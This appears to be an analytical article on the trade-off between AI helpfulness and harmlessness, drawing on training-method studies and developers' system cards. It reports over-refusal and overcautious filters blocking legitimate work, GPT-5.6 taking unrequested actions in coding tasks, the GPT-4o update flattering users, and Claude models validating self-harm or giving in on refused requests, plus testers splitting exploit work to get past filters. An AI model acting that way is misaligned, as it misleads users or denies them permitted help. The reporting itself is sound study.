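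The largest losses may occur when the format leaves no space for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on difficult maths problems. The model solved 60% when it wrote freely and 51% when it had to return valid JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. When it had to answer through a function call, it skipped its working and solved only 10%. A model that skips its working may also miss signs that a request is harmful, which is another argument for letting it reason before it has to follow the format.

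## Is there a Pareto frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness?

Some of the changes described so far made a model more helpful and less harmless, while others improved it on one goal with little loss on the other. Researchers often plot such results with one axis for each goal and call the outer edge of the points a Pareto frontier. An option on the frontier can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other.

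Any set of compared models has a Pareto frontier by definition, so the existence of one is little evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Developers can make a particular model more cautious or more permissive, which usually improves it on one goal and worsens it on the other. But nobody has shown that today's best models are close to a limit that no future model could pass.

### When one model beats another

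Model A dominates model B if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one:

helpfulness(A) ≥ helpfulness(B) and harmlessness(A) ≥ harmlessness(B), with at least one of them strictly greater

A model is on the frontier if no other model in the comparison dominates it. Suppose model A scores 70 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness, model B scores 80 and 85, and model C scores 75 and 80. B dominates C because it scores higher on both. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the frontier, and choosing between them means deciding how much each goal matters.

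Every finite set of models has a frontier in this sense, because the most helpful model is always on it, or the most harmless of the most helpful if several tie. No other model can be at least as helpful and also better on either goal. A line through the outermost points on a chart is therefore not evidence that the goals conflict, and the whole frontier may be a single model that is both the most helpful and the most harmless.

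It is more informative to find that a developer can move one model along a curve, trading some helpfulness for harmlessness or the reverse. Showing this requires an experiment that changes only one setting, as when Wolf and colleagues varied the strength of a steering vector.

A much stronger claim is that no possible model could beat today's best models on both goals. A single better model would refute it. Proving it would take a mathematical argument about all possible models, because even after years of failed attempts, researchers might have missed the right method. Nobody has such an argument that covers ordinary use.

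### Adding the goals together or capping the harm

Developers have two standard ways to train for both goals at once. The simpler one is a weighted sum, which Liu (2025), in *PEO*, describes as the general practice in reinforcement learning with several goals. With two goals, training maximises the average of

w × helpfulness score + (1 − w) × harmlessness score − β × (distance from the starting model)

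where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The best model under this formula multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(weighted score/β), up to a constant, just as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a full answer or a refusal, and β is 1. The full answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores 0 and 2. With w = 0.5, the weighted scores are 0 and 1, so the trained model refuses 73% of the time. With w = 0.7, the weighted scores are 1.2 and 0.6, and it refuses 35% of the time. Training at several values of w traces a curve of helpfulness against harmlessness.

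The other way is to maximise helpfulness under a cap on harm. Josef Dai and colleagues introduced this in 2023 as Safe RLHF. One model scores each reply for helpfulness and another gives it a cost, which is above zero if the reply is unsafe. Training then solves

maximise average helpfulness − β × (distance from the starting model), subject to average cost ≤ cap

The algorithm subtracts λ × cost from the helpfulness score. It raises λ when the average cost is over the cap and lowers it when the average is under the cap. The developer sets the cap according to how much harm to tolerate and doesn't have to choose λ.

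A cap on the average can let a terrible reply through if the others are mild enough. Ninety-nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 average −0.49, which satisfies a cap of zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, put the limit on every reply instead. They give any unsafe reply a score of minus infinity, so the ideal model never produces one. They then turn this rule into a simple change to the training data for direct preference optimisation:

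- If the more helpful reply in a pair is safe, they keep the pair.
- If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, so the model learns to prefer the safe one.
- If both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

SafeDPO has an optional extra term that pushes safe and unsafe replies further apart. Its proof assumes that the starting model has some chance of giving a safe reply to every prompt, which is reasonable because the model can usually refuse. A trained model only approximates the ideal one. An automatic scorer rated about 97% of SafeDPO's replies safe.

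Kim and colleagues compared seven training methods on XSTest, using its 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. SACPO trains for helpfulness and harmlessness in stages, and P-SACPO is a variant of it.

| Training method | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate | On the frontier? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 14.5% | 0% | Yes |
| DPO without pairs that favour an unsafe reply | 26.5% | 0.4% | Yes |
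| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% | Yes |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% | Yes |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% | No |
| DPO for harmlessness only | 81.5% | 4.0% | No |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% | Yes |

Training for harmlessness alone produced more harmful replies and more over-refusal than SACPO, P-SACPO or Safe RLHF, so a developer using it could have reduced both by switching to one of those methods. Among the better methods, though, the last gains in harmlessness came with a much larger increase in over-refusal. Going from helpfulness-only training to P-SACPO raised the harmless response rate by 70 points and over-refusal by 1.2 points. Going from P-SACPO to SafeDPO raised the harmless response rate by another 15.5 points and over-refusal by another 11.2.

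Kim and colleagues call this a structural trade-off, and a strict ban on unsafe replies would plausibly make a model more likely to refuse innocent prompts that sound dangerous. But the table compares only seven methods on small models, so another method might do better. Some of the differences between methods are also tiny. SACPO and P-SACPO, for example, differ by three prompts on each measure.

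### Models that a weighted sum can't find

A weighted sum can miss some models on the frontier, whatever weights the developer tries. Suppose only three models are possible:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

No model dominates B, but its weighted sum is 4 at every weight, while either A or C always scores at least 5. On a chart, maximizing a weighted sum means sliding a straight line inwards until it touches a point, and B sits in a dent, so the line always touches A or C first. A developer can still select B by choosing the most helpful model with a harmlessness score of at least 4.

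The dent disappears if the developer can mix models. A service that sent each request to A or C at random would average 5 on both goals and beat B. A language model already picks its replies at random, so in theory it could learn any such mixture, and a weighted sum of average scores would then leave no dents. Real networks may not learn these mixtures. Some mixtures would also be unacceptable, since a service that gave full instructions to half of all would-be poisoners would not be moderately safe.

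### Curves from blended models

Retraining a model at many different weights is expensive. Blending is cheaper, because it needs only one model trained for each goal. Liu trained one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and averaged their parameters:

blended parameters = λ × helpful copy + (1 − λ) × harmless copy

Moving λ from 0 to 1 produces a series of models with no further training. Liu then extrapolated by adding an extra multiple of the changes that each copy had learned. The table gives scores for the first Llama 7B model on prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected. A lower cost is better.

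| Version | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.31 | −7.86 |
| DPO for harmlessness | 3.93 | −12.43 |
| DPO for both | 5.49 | −9.32 |
| Plain blend | 4.11 | −9.55 |
| Safe RLHF, most harmless version | 2.12 | −15.03 |
| Extrapolated blend | 13.59 | −12.67 |

The plain blend falls into a dent like the one around model B. Sending half of the prompts to each single-goal model would average 5.12 for helpfulness and −10.15 for cost, both better than the blend's scores. A curve traced by blending can therefore lie well inside what the same two models could achieve together, so treating it as a limit would be a mistake.

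The extrapolated blend beat both single-goal models on both scores, although Safe RLHF still had a lower cost. This seems to be strong evidence that the single-goal models were nowhere near a limit, though it rests entirely on automatic scores. The blend's helpfulness score was more than twice that of the model trained only for helpfulness, which is slightly suspicious because reward models can overrate text from a model pushed far from its starting point. On another set of prompts, called Vicuna, the blend had a slightly worse cost than either single-goal model.

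Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also trained models on reversed preferences, so that one learned to be unhelpful and another to be harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful one's gives a preference vector for helpfulness, and they made one for harmlessness in the same way. The final model is

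starting model + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

and a user can adjust a and b in seconds. Liang and colleagues report that changing these strengths shifts the model's behaviour smoothly, which is what moving along a curve requires.

They also set both strengths to 1 and compared the method with Safe RLHF and Reward Soup, an older way of blending models trained for each goal. Each cell gives helpfulness, then harmlessness, and higher is better for both.

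| Model and judge | Reward Soup | Safe RLHF | Preference vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, reward and cost models | 0.46 / 4.76 | 0.94 / 5.04 | 1.39 / 3.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4o | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.64 / 7.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward and cost models | 1.81 / 5.57 | 1.58 / 5.44 | 2.00 / 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B, reward and cost models | −1.81 / 2.90 | −3.69 / 1.69 | 1.34 / 2.47 |

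Preference vectors produced the most helpful model every time but never the most harmless one. On the smallest Llama model, Safe RLHF dominated Reward Soup when the reward and cost models were the judges, but the order reversed when GPT-4o was the judge. Both evaluations scored the same trained models, so a frontier can depend on the judge as well as on the training.

Using human judges instead of automatic scorers can also change the frontier. Five people rated replies from Kim and colleagues' models to 100 questions. The starting model, which had learned only from example replies, scored 0.87 for helpfulness and 0.43 for safety, while SafeDPO scored 0.50 and 0.94, so neither was better on both goals. The automatic scorers had put the starting model well behind SafeDPO on both. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions. Many of the questions were unsafe, so the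 helpfulness scores depend heavily on whether a judge counts a dangerous answer as helpful.

### Claude models with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives figures for both helpfulness and harmlessness from the same tests, so it can be used to look for a Pareto frontier among commercial models.

| Model | Harmless response rate, no system prompt | Over-refusal rate, no system prompt | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
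|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both dominate Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. That leaves Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the frontier, where they seem to form a neat curve: each gain in harmlessness comes with slightly more over-refusal.

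Most of that curve is noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters, and these tests measure the models without their filters. The 0.15-point gap between them is roughly how much the result can vary with no change to the model. Fable 5.1 is on the frontier only because it refused 0% of benign prompts and Fable 5 refused 0.01%, with a margin of error as large as the difference. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 2.27 points lower than Fable 5's, about three times its margin of error of 0.73. If the over-refusal rates are treated as tied, Fable 5 beat every other model except Mythos 5.

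The order reverses on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 gave harmless responses at practically the same rate there, but Fable 5.1 refused fewer benign prompts. A company that builds its own product without such instructions can't assume that the best model on claude.ai is also best for its customers.

The system prompt is also good evidence that developers can trade one goal for the other without retraining. It raised the harmless response rates of all four models by 2.2 to 4.9 percentage points and their over-refusal rates by 0.34 to 0.95 points. The trade-off was best for Fable 5.1. With the prompt, it assisted with about 5 in 1,000 harmful requests instead of 53, and refused three or four in 1,000 benign ones instead of none.

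Whether the system prompt is worthwhile depends partly on how often people send each kind of request. If benign requests on sensitive subjects outnumber harmful ones by 14 to 1, it causes about one needless refusal for each harmful reply it prevents. At 100 to 1, it causes about seven. Many people would still accept that, since one useful reply to a poisoner can do far more damage than seven needless refusals.

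### What over-refusal leaves out

A low over-refusal rate provides little evidence that a model is helpful, because it only shows that the model attempted an answer. A vague, mistaken or preachy answer counts as much as an excellent one, so a weak model that attempts every request would appear on the chart as perfectly helpful.

The measure also has almost no room left for improvement. In 2025, Anthropic already reported over-refusal rates of 0.05% for Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1, and Fable 5.1 achieved 0%. Later models might become far more useful without any change in their over-refusal rate.

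A model may even lose points for some helpful replies. Without a system prompt, most of Fable 5.1's shortfall compared with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the strict grading flagged replies like the one about safer injections. Some of that advice might protect people who will take the drug anyway, but the harmful-request test can only count it as a failure, and the benign-request test doesn't cover it.

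### The price of filters

The Claude figures also leave out the filters that screen requests before the model answers them. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic made the filters overcautious so that it could release the model sooner, and at launch it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It said that requests were sent to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

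People who test models triggered the filters more often. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's test without the filters, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign prompts. The prompts were different, but the contrast shows that an over-refusal rate measured without the filters can be a poor guide to what customers receive.

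The loss of helpfulness depends heavily on what happens to a blocked request. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a plain refusal unless they turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8, so some of them may have seen results closer to the second figure. Across the whole Vals index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average can hide a loss of helpfulness in one subject, just as it can hide a loss of harmlessness.

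Falling back to a weaker model doesn't always recover so much. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 make a cleaner comparison, because they have identical weights and differ only in their filters. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out from Anthropic's own table that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The cybersecurity filters caused the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with attacks.

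The filters provide a lot of protection in return. Without them, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1, which has the filters, and didn't get a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions they did get one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't measure the benefit exactly, but it is clearly large. Neither model dominates the other, because Fable 5.1 is safer for the public and Mythos 5.1 is more useful to a security team.

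Developers can also improve the filters themselves. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The drop alone doesn't show how many of those blocks had been mistakes. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters are better evidence that filters can improve. They blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's and resisted an automated attacker about as well, so the model became more helpful with no measured loss of harmlessness. Part of the overall fall in blocking, though, came from a policy change that lets everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code.

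### Do safer models refuse more?

OR-Bench compared dozens of models in 2024 and found a strong correlation between how often they rejected harmful prompts and how often they rejected innocent ones. This suggested that developers had mostly been adjusting how readily their models refuse, without making them much better at telling harmful prompts from innocent ones.

More recent results are mixed. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the seven training methods Kim and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between harmlessness and over-refusal works out at 0.72. For the Claude models, it is 0.4 without a system prompt, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model, and 0 on claude.ai. Four models from one company are far too few to show that the old pattern has gone. It persists in at least one area. In Anthropic's tests,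 Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, helped with more legitimate security tasks than any other model and refused the fewest malicious ones.

Even a strong negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness wouldn't show that there is a limit to how well a model can do on both. The correlation describes the trend across all the models, many of them badly trained, while a Pareto frontier depends only on the best ones. A new model could beat all the others on both goals and barely change the correlation.

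### Where a real limit could lie

On tests like Anthropic's, a model could in principle get a perfect score on both goals. The harmful and benign prompts are on separate lists, so a model that always recognised the difference would have a harmless response rate of 100% and an over-refusal rate of 0%. The best possible frontier on such a test is therefore a single point. Today's models fall short of it because they make mistakes, and it is an open question how many of those mistakes better training can remove.

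The tradeoff is unavoidable when harmful and legitimate users send identical words, as with Wybitul's question about viral proteins. If the model can only answer or refuse, the frontier is a straight line that includes every answer rate from 0% to 100%, and training can't move it.

But the frontier moves when the system can give partial answers, as safe-completion training allows, or check who its users are. A system that does both can give verified researchers the full answer and everyone else an overview. Anthropic already sells its strongest model this way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are again the same model with different filters. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the version with looser filters.

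## What developers' own reports show about successive releases

AI companies replace their models every few months, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major release. The cards show that some deployed models became less harmless in certain ways as they became more helpful. Most of these losses affected only a few categories, and the companies often reduced them with a later update or a new system prompt. Users could not see the losses just by opening the app, but they could usually find them by reading the cards carefully.

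The cards can't show that the gains caused the losses. A new model differs from the old one in its data, its training and sometimes the policy it follows, so a gain and a loss in the same release may be unrelated.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known loss of harmlessness that nobody measured before release involved flattery, not refusals. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

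The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

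An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The honest reply scores higher on the main reward alone. If user ratings make up a third of the total, both replies score 0.6, and with any more weight on ratings the flattering reply scores higher.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

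The A/B tests were unlikely to settle the question because they measured whether users liked the replies, which is what the new reward had trained the model to achieve.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release checks:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good.
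- Sycophancy tests became part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight, and some users can volunteer to try a model early.
- OpenAI promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

People noticed the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They would have been much less likely to notice the model becoming more willing to explain how to make a weapon, since few of them ask about that. OpenAI didn't report any change in refusals, so the episode is an example of a model harming users by agreeing with them, but it is little evidence about how the model handles requests for dangerous help.

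### GPT-5.5 Instant by category

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included a table showing where safety scores had fallen. The table compares GPT-5.5 Instant, a new version of the fast model in ChatGPT, with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. Each score is the share of replies that didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points |
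|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.5% | 93.4% | +0.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.7% | 95.7% | +3.0 |
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | −5.7 |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | −7.7 |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | −16.4* |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | −5.1* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 |

The prompts are deliberately difficult and based on cases that earlier models handled badly, so the 30% figure for forbidden gore doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. The model's responses became slightly safer in the two largest categories of practical help with crime, violent and nonviolent. The biggest fall in safety was in one of the less dangerous categories, since OpenAI's gore category covers only graphic descriptions, not help with violence.

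Meanwhile the model became more helpful. Its score on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well a model helps clinicians, rose from 32.9 to 38.4 out of 100, and it made fewer factual errors. The safety section doesn't report how often the model refused acceptable requests, so it isn't clear whether these refusals became less common.

The asterisks mark changes that OpenAI considers statistically significant according to an exact paired McNemar test. Hate has no asterisk, although it fell further than sexual content. This can happen because the test doesn't look only at the size of the fall. Both models answer the same prompts, and the test ignores every prompt on which they got the same verdict. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss, as likely to favour the old model as the new one. The test then works out

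p = 2 × probability of k or fewer heads in n tosses

where n is the number of prompts on which the verdicts differ and k is the smaller of the two models' wins. A result usually counts as significant if p is below 0.05. In these invented examples, both models answer 100 prompts.

| Only the old model was safe | Only the new model was safe | Net fall | p |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | 0.002 |
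| 20 | 10 | 10 points | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 points | 0.063 |

The first two falls are the same size, but only the first is statistically significant. In the second, the models disagreed on many prompts in both directions, so a difference of ten could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI describes the new model as "comparable" in every category without an asterisk, which means only that the test did not detect a difference. The prompt set may be too small to detect one. All the published extremism scores are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the set has 53 prompts. The fall from 100% to 94.3% would then be three prompts (p = 0.25). If the old model had a perfect score, the new one would have to fail at least six prompts for the difference to be significant, so it could score 90.6% and still count as comparable.

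Looking at each category separately can also hide a small loss across many of them. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on 13 of 15 tests: six of these eight categories, all four tests with images, and all three tests with simulated conversations about mental health. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The true chance is higher because the tests overlap, but the pattern deserved a mention.

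The model also did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. OpenAI called this result "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test.

### When a lower score isn't a loss

A model can score lower on a harm test because it complies with requests it should accept. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the slower reasoning model released in April, reports that the score on hate fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The earlier model may have scored higher partly because it declined to translate such text. If so, some of the apparent loss of harmlessness was a gain in helpfulness.

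The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI left the low score in the table. But developers have more reason to investigate a bad result than a good one. If they correct only the mistakes that make a new model look worse, their reports will gradually become too favourable. Outsiders can't check for this without seeing the prompts.

### From GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August with new versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) also retests the older models, so it shows which of the earlier losses were real. An asterisk marks a score that OpenAI considers significantly lower than the June update's.

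| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5%* |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4%* |
| Self-harm, single reply | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1%* |
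| HealthBench Professional (score) | 32.9 | 38.4 | – | – | 54.0 |

The hate score no longer falls between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, perhaps because OpenAI corrected the test after finding the translation problem. The fall in the gore score is larger than before, at nearly 21 points, so it was almost certainly real. Across the same 15 tests as in May, GPT-5.5 Instant now scores lower on ten, higher on four and the same on one. Chance could easily produce that result, so the evidence for a general decline is weaker than it looked.

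The gore score recovered almost completely with the next update. Until then, GPT-5.5 Instant users had a version with weaker limits on gore. OpenAI had a separate filter to catch graphic erotica in ChatGPT, but the only extra protection it described against gore was for users it believed to be under 18.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern. It scored far higher on HealthBench Professional and made about 60% fewer factual errors, but OpenAI also reports lower scores on gore, sexual content and simulated conversations about self-harm. It says it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and that it will investigate why the results differ. Both results could be correct. The simulated users push the model towards mistakes and most real users don't, so a weakness that affects a few vulnerable people might hardly change the average.

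The August tests miss large improvements as well as large losses. On prompts about eating disorders from users under 18, the score rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

Over the whole period, harmlessness doesn't appear to have fallen steadily as helpfulness rose. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and the August version of Sol, the HealthBench Professional score rose by 21 points and harmlessness improved in five of the eight categories. The score for gore fell by about five points, extremism by what appears to be two prompts and hate by one. Later versions recovered most of the losses seen from one version to the next.

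One might expect this if developers can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness but don't check every side effect before each release. It would also fit a real conflict between the two that better safety training kept overcoming. Only a controlled comparison, like the one Yuan and colleagues ran for safe-completion training, could distinguish these explanations.

### How often losses reach ordinary users

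Difficult prompts help find a model's weaknesses, but they don't show how often users encounter them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tries to forecast that frequency for the July release of GPT-5.6. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each write a new one. An automatic grader then counted violations in both sets of replies.

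The forecast was that violations involving sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and that bad replies about mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. That is roughly 20 more sexual content violations and ten fewer bad mental health replies per 100,000 replies. The overall rate stayed about the same.

The same change can be described as a 40% increase or as 20 more violations per 100,000 replies, though the first sounds more alarming. Even the smaller-sounding figure would mean about 200,000 more violations in a billion replies, so the low percentage isn't a reason to ignore the change. The evidence for the change is modest, however, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't adjust for testing many categories. At that threshold, testing ten categories with no real change would produce about one false alarm on average.

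The July card opens with six points. In the first, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody asked for. In the second, it warns that stronger cybersecurity filters may hinder legitimate users.

By contrast, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resisted jailbreaks far better than Sol and refused slightly more harmless questions about biology. Outside testers have also found that resistance to misuse rose between some versions and fell between others.

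### Long conversations with Claude

Anthropic's cards report a different kind of loss, mainly in long conversations. In its multi-turn tests, one Claude model plays a user who follows a plan written by Anthropic's policy experts, and the model under test replies. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. These are the success rates for conversations about suicide and self-harm, with margins of error in brackets.

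| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | – |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

(The first five rows are from Anthropic's card of June 2026 and the others from Anthropic's card of September. The September card gives Fable 5 a score of 100% on claude.ai, probably because the system prompt or the test had changed.)

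On single messages about the same subject, Mythos 5 gave a harmless reply 99.67% of the time, but it handled barely half of the long conversations properly. Part of the gap arises because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each reply right 94% of the time will get ten in a row right only 54% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The simulated users also apply pressure, which makes mistakes more likely as the conversation goes on.

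The drop from 70% for Mythos Preview to 54% for Mythos 5 is large, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance. Anthropic still called it a regression. OpenAI would probably have called the two scores comparable, because that is the convention in its cards when a difference is this uncertain. Counting the regressions each company reports is therefore a poor way to compare them.

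Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker on self-harm than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, which haven't been shown to reduce the urge. It also introduced diagnoses the user hadn't mentioned, and sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope. But it was better at responding to hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change. The problems were bad support rather than instructions for self-harm, but bad support can be dangerous to someone in crisis.

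In other areas, reviewers thought Mythos 5 had become better at judging a conversation as a whole. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones already added up to. It could also be too forthcoming. When a user asked about the warning signs of grooming, it gave specific examples of what groomers say, in more detail than Mythos Preview gave. The model recognised that someone could misuse the answer, but added warnings instead of leaving the details out.

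Anthropic found Opus 5, released in July, about as safe as Opus 4.8 in long conversations. Opus 5's replies about reducing the harm from risky behaviour were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Ordinary helpfulness could plausibly have caused this, because a thorough answer is usually a better one, but Anthropic didn't test whether training for thoroughness was the cause.

Anthropic found Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 roughly as safe as Mythos 5 overall, but worse in conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted and sometimes gave in on requests it had already refused. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist if the user called the request an academic exercise. In conversations about self-harm, it suggested substitutes for self-harm less often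 and was more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts.

For this release, Anthropic also replaced its influence-operations test with a stricter one that counts partial help as harmful, so a lower score than in the previous card wouldn't mean that the model had become worse.

Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic says it improved at coding, reasoning and vision. A more capable model can do more damage with each harmful reply, so a harmless response rate that stays the same across several releases is not enough to show that the risk has stayed the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on a research exercise that included work on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for earlier work done with Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 has filters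 partly because more capable models can do more damage.

### What the system prompt repaired

Anthropic fixed many of these weaknesses by adding instructions to the system prompt on claude.ai. The prompt raised Fable 5's success rate on self-harm tests from 58% to 96%, and Fable 5.1's from 60% to 94%. In multi-turn tests of child safety, Fable 5.1's success rate rose from 84% to 100%. The prompt also made both models slightly less helpful, raising their over-refusal rates on harmless questions about suicide and self-harm from 0% to about 0.45%.

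Some behaviours were harder to change. Anthropic reported in June that the prompt reduced suggestions of substitutes for self-harm but had less effect on the model's tendency to call self-harm an effective way to cope. In September, Mythos 5.1 suggested fewer substitutes even without a prompt, so the weights had apparently improved in this respect. It still tended to validate self-harm as a way to cope, and the new prompt only partly fixed this.

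Something similar happened with advice about illegal drugs. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic used the system prompt to tell it not to give doses or drug combinations, and said that training the model to make this distinction was a priority. Three months later, requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall on single harmful requests. An instruction can be a quick, effective fix, but it may also make the underlying problem seem less urgent.

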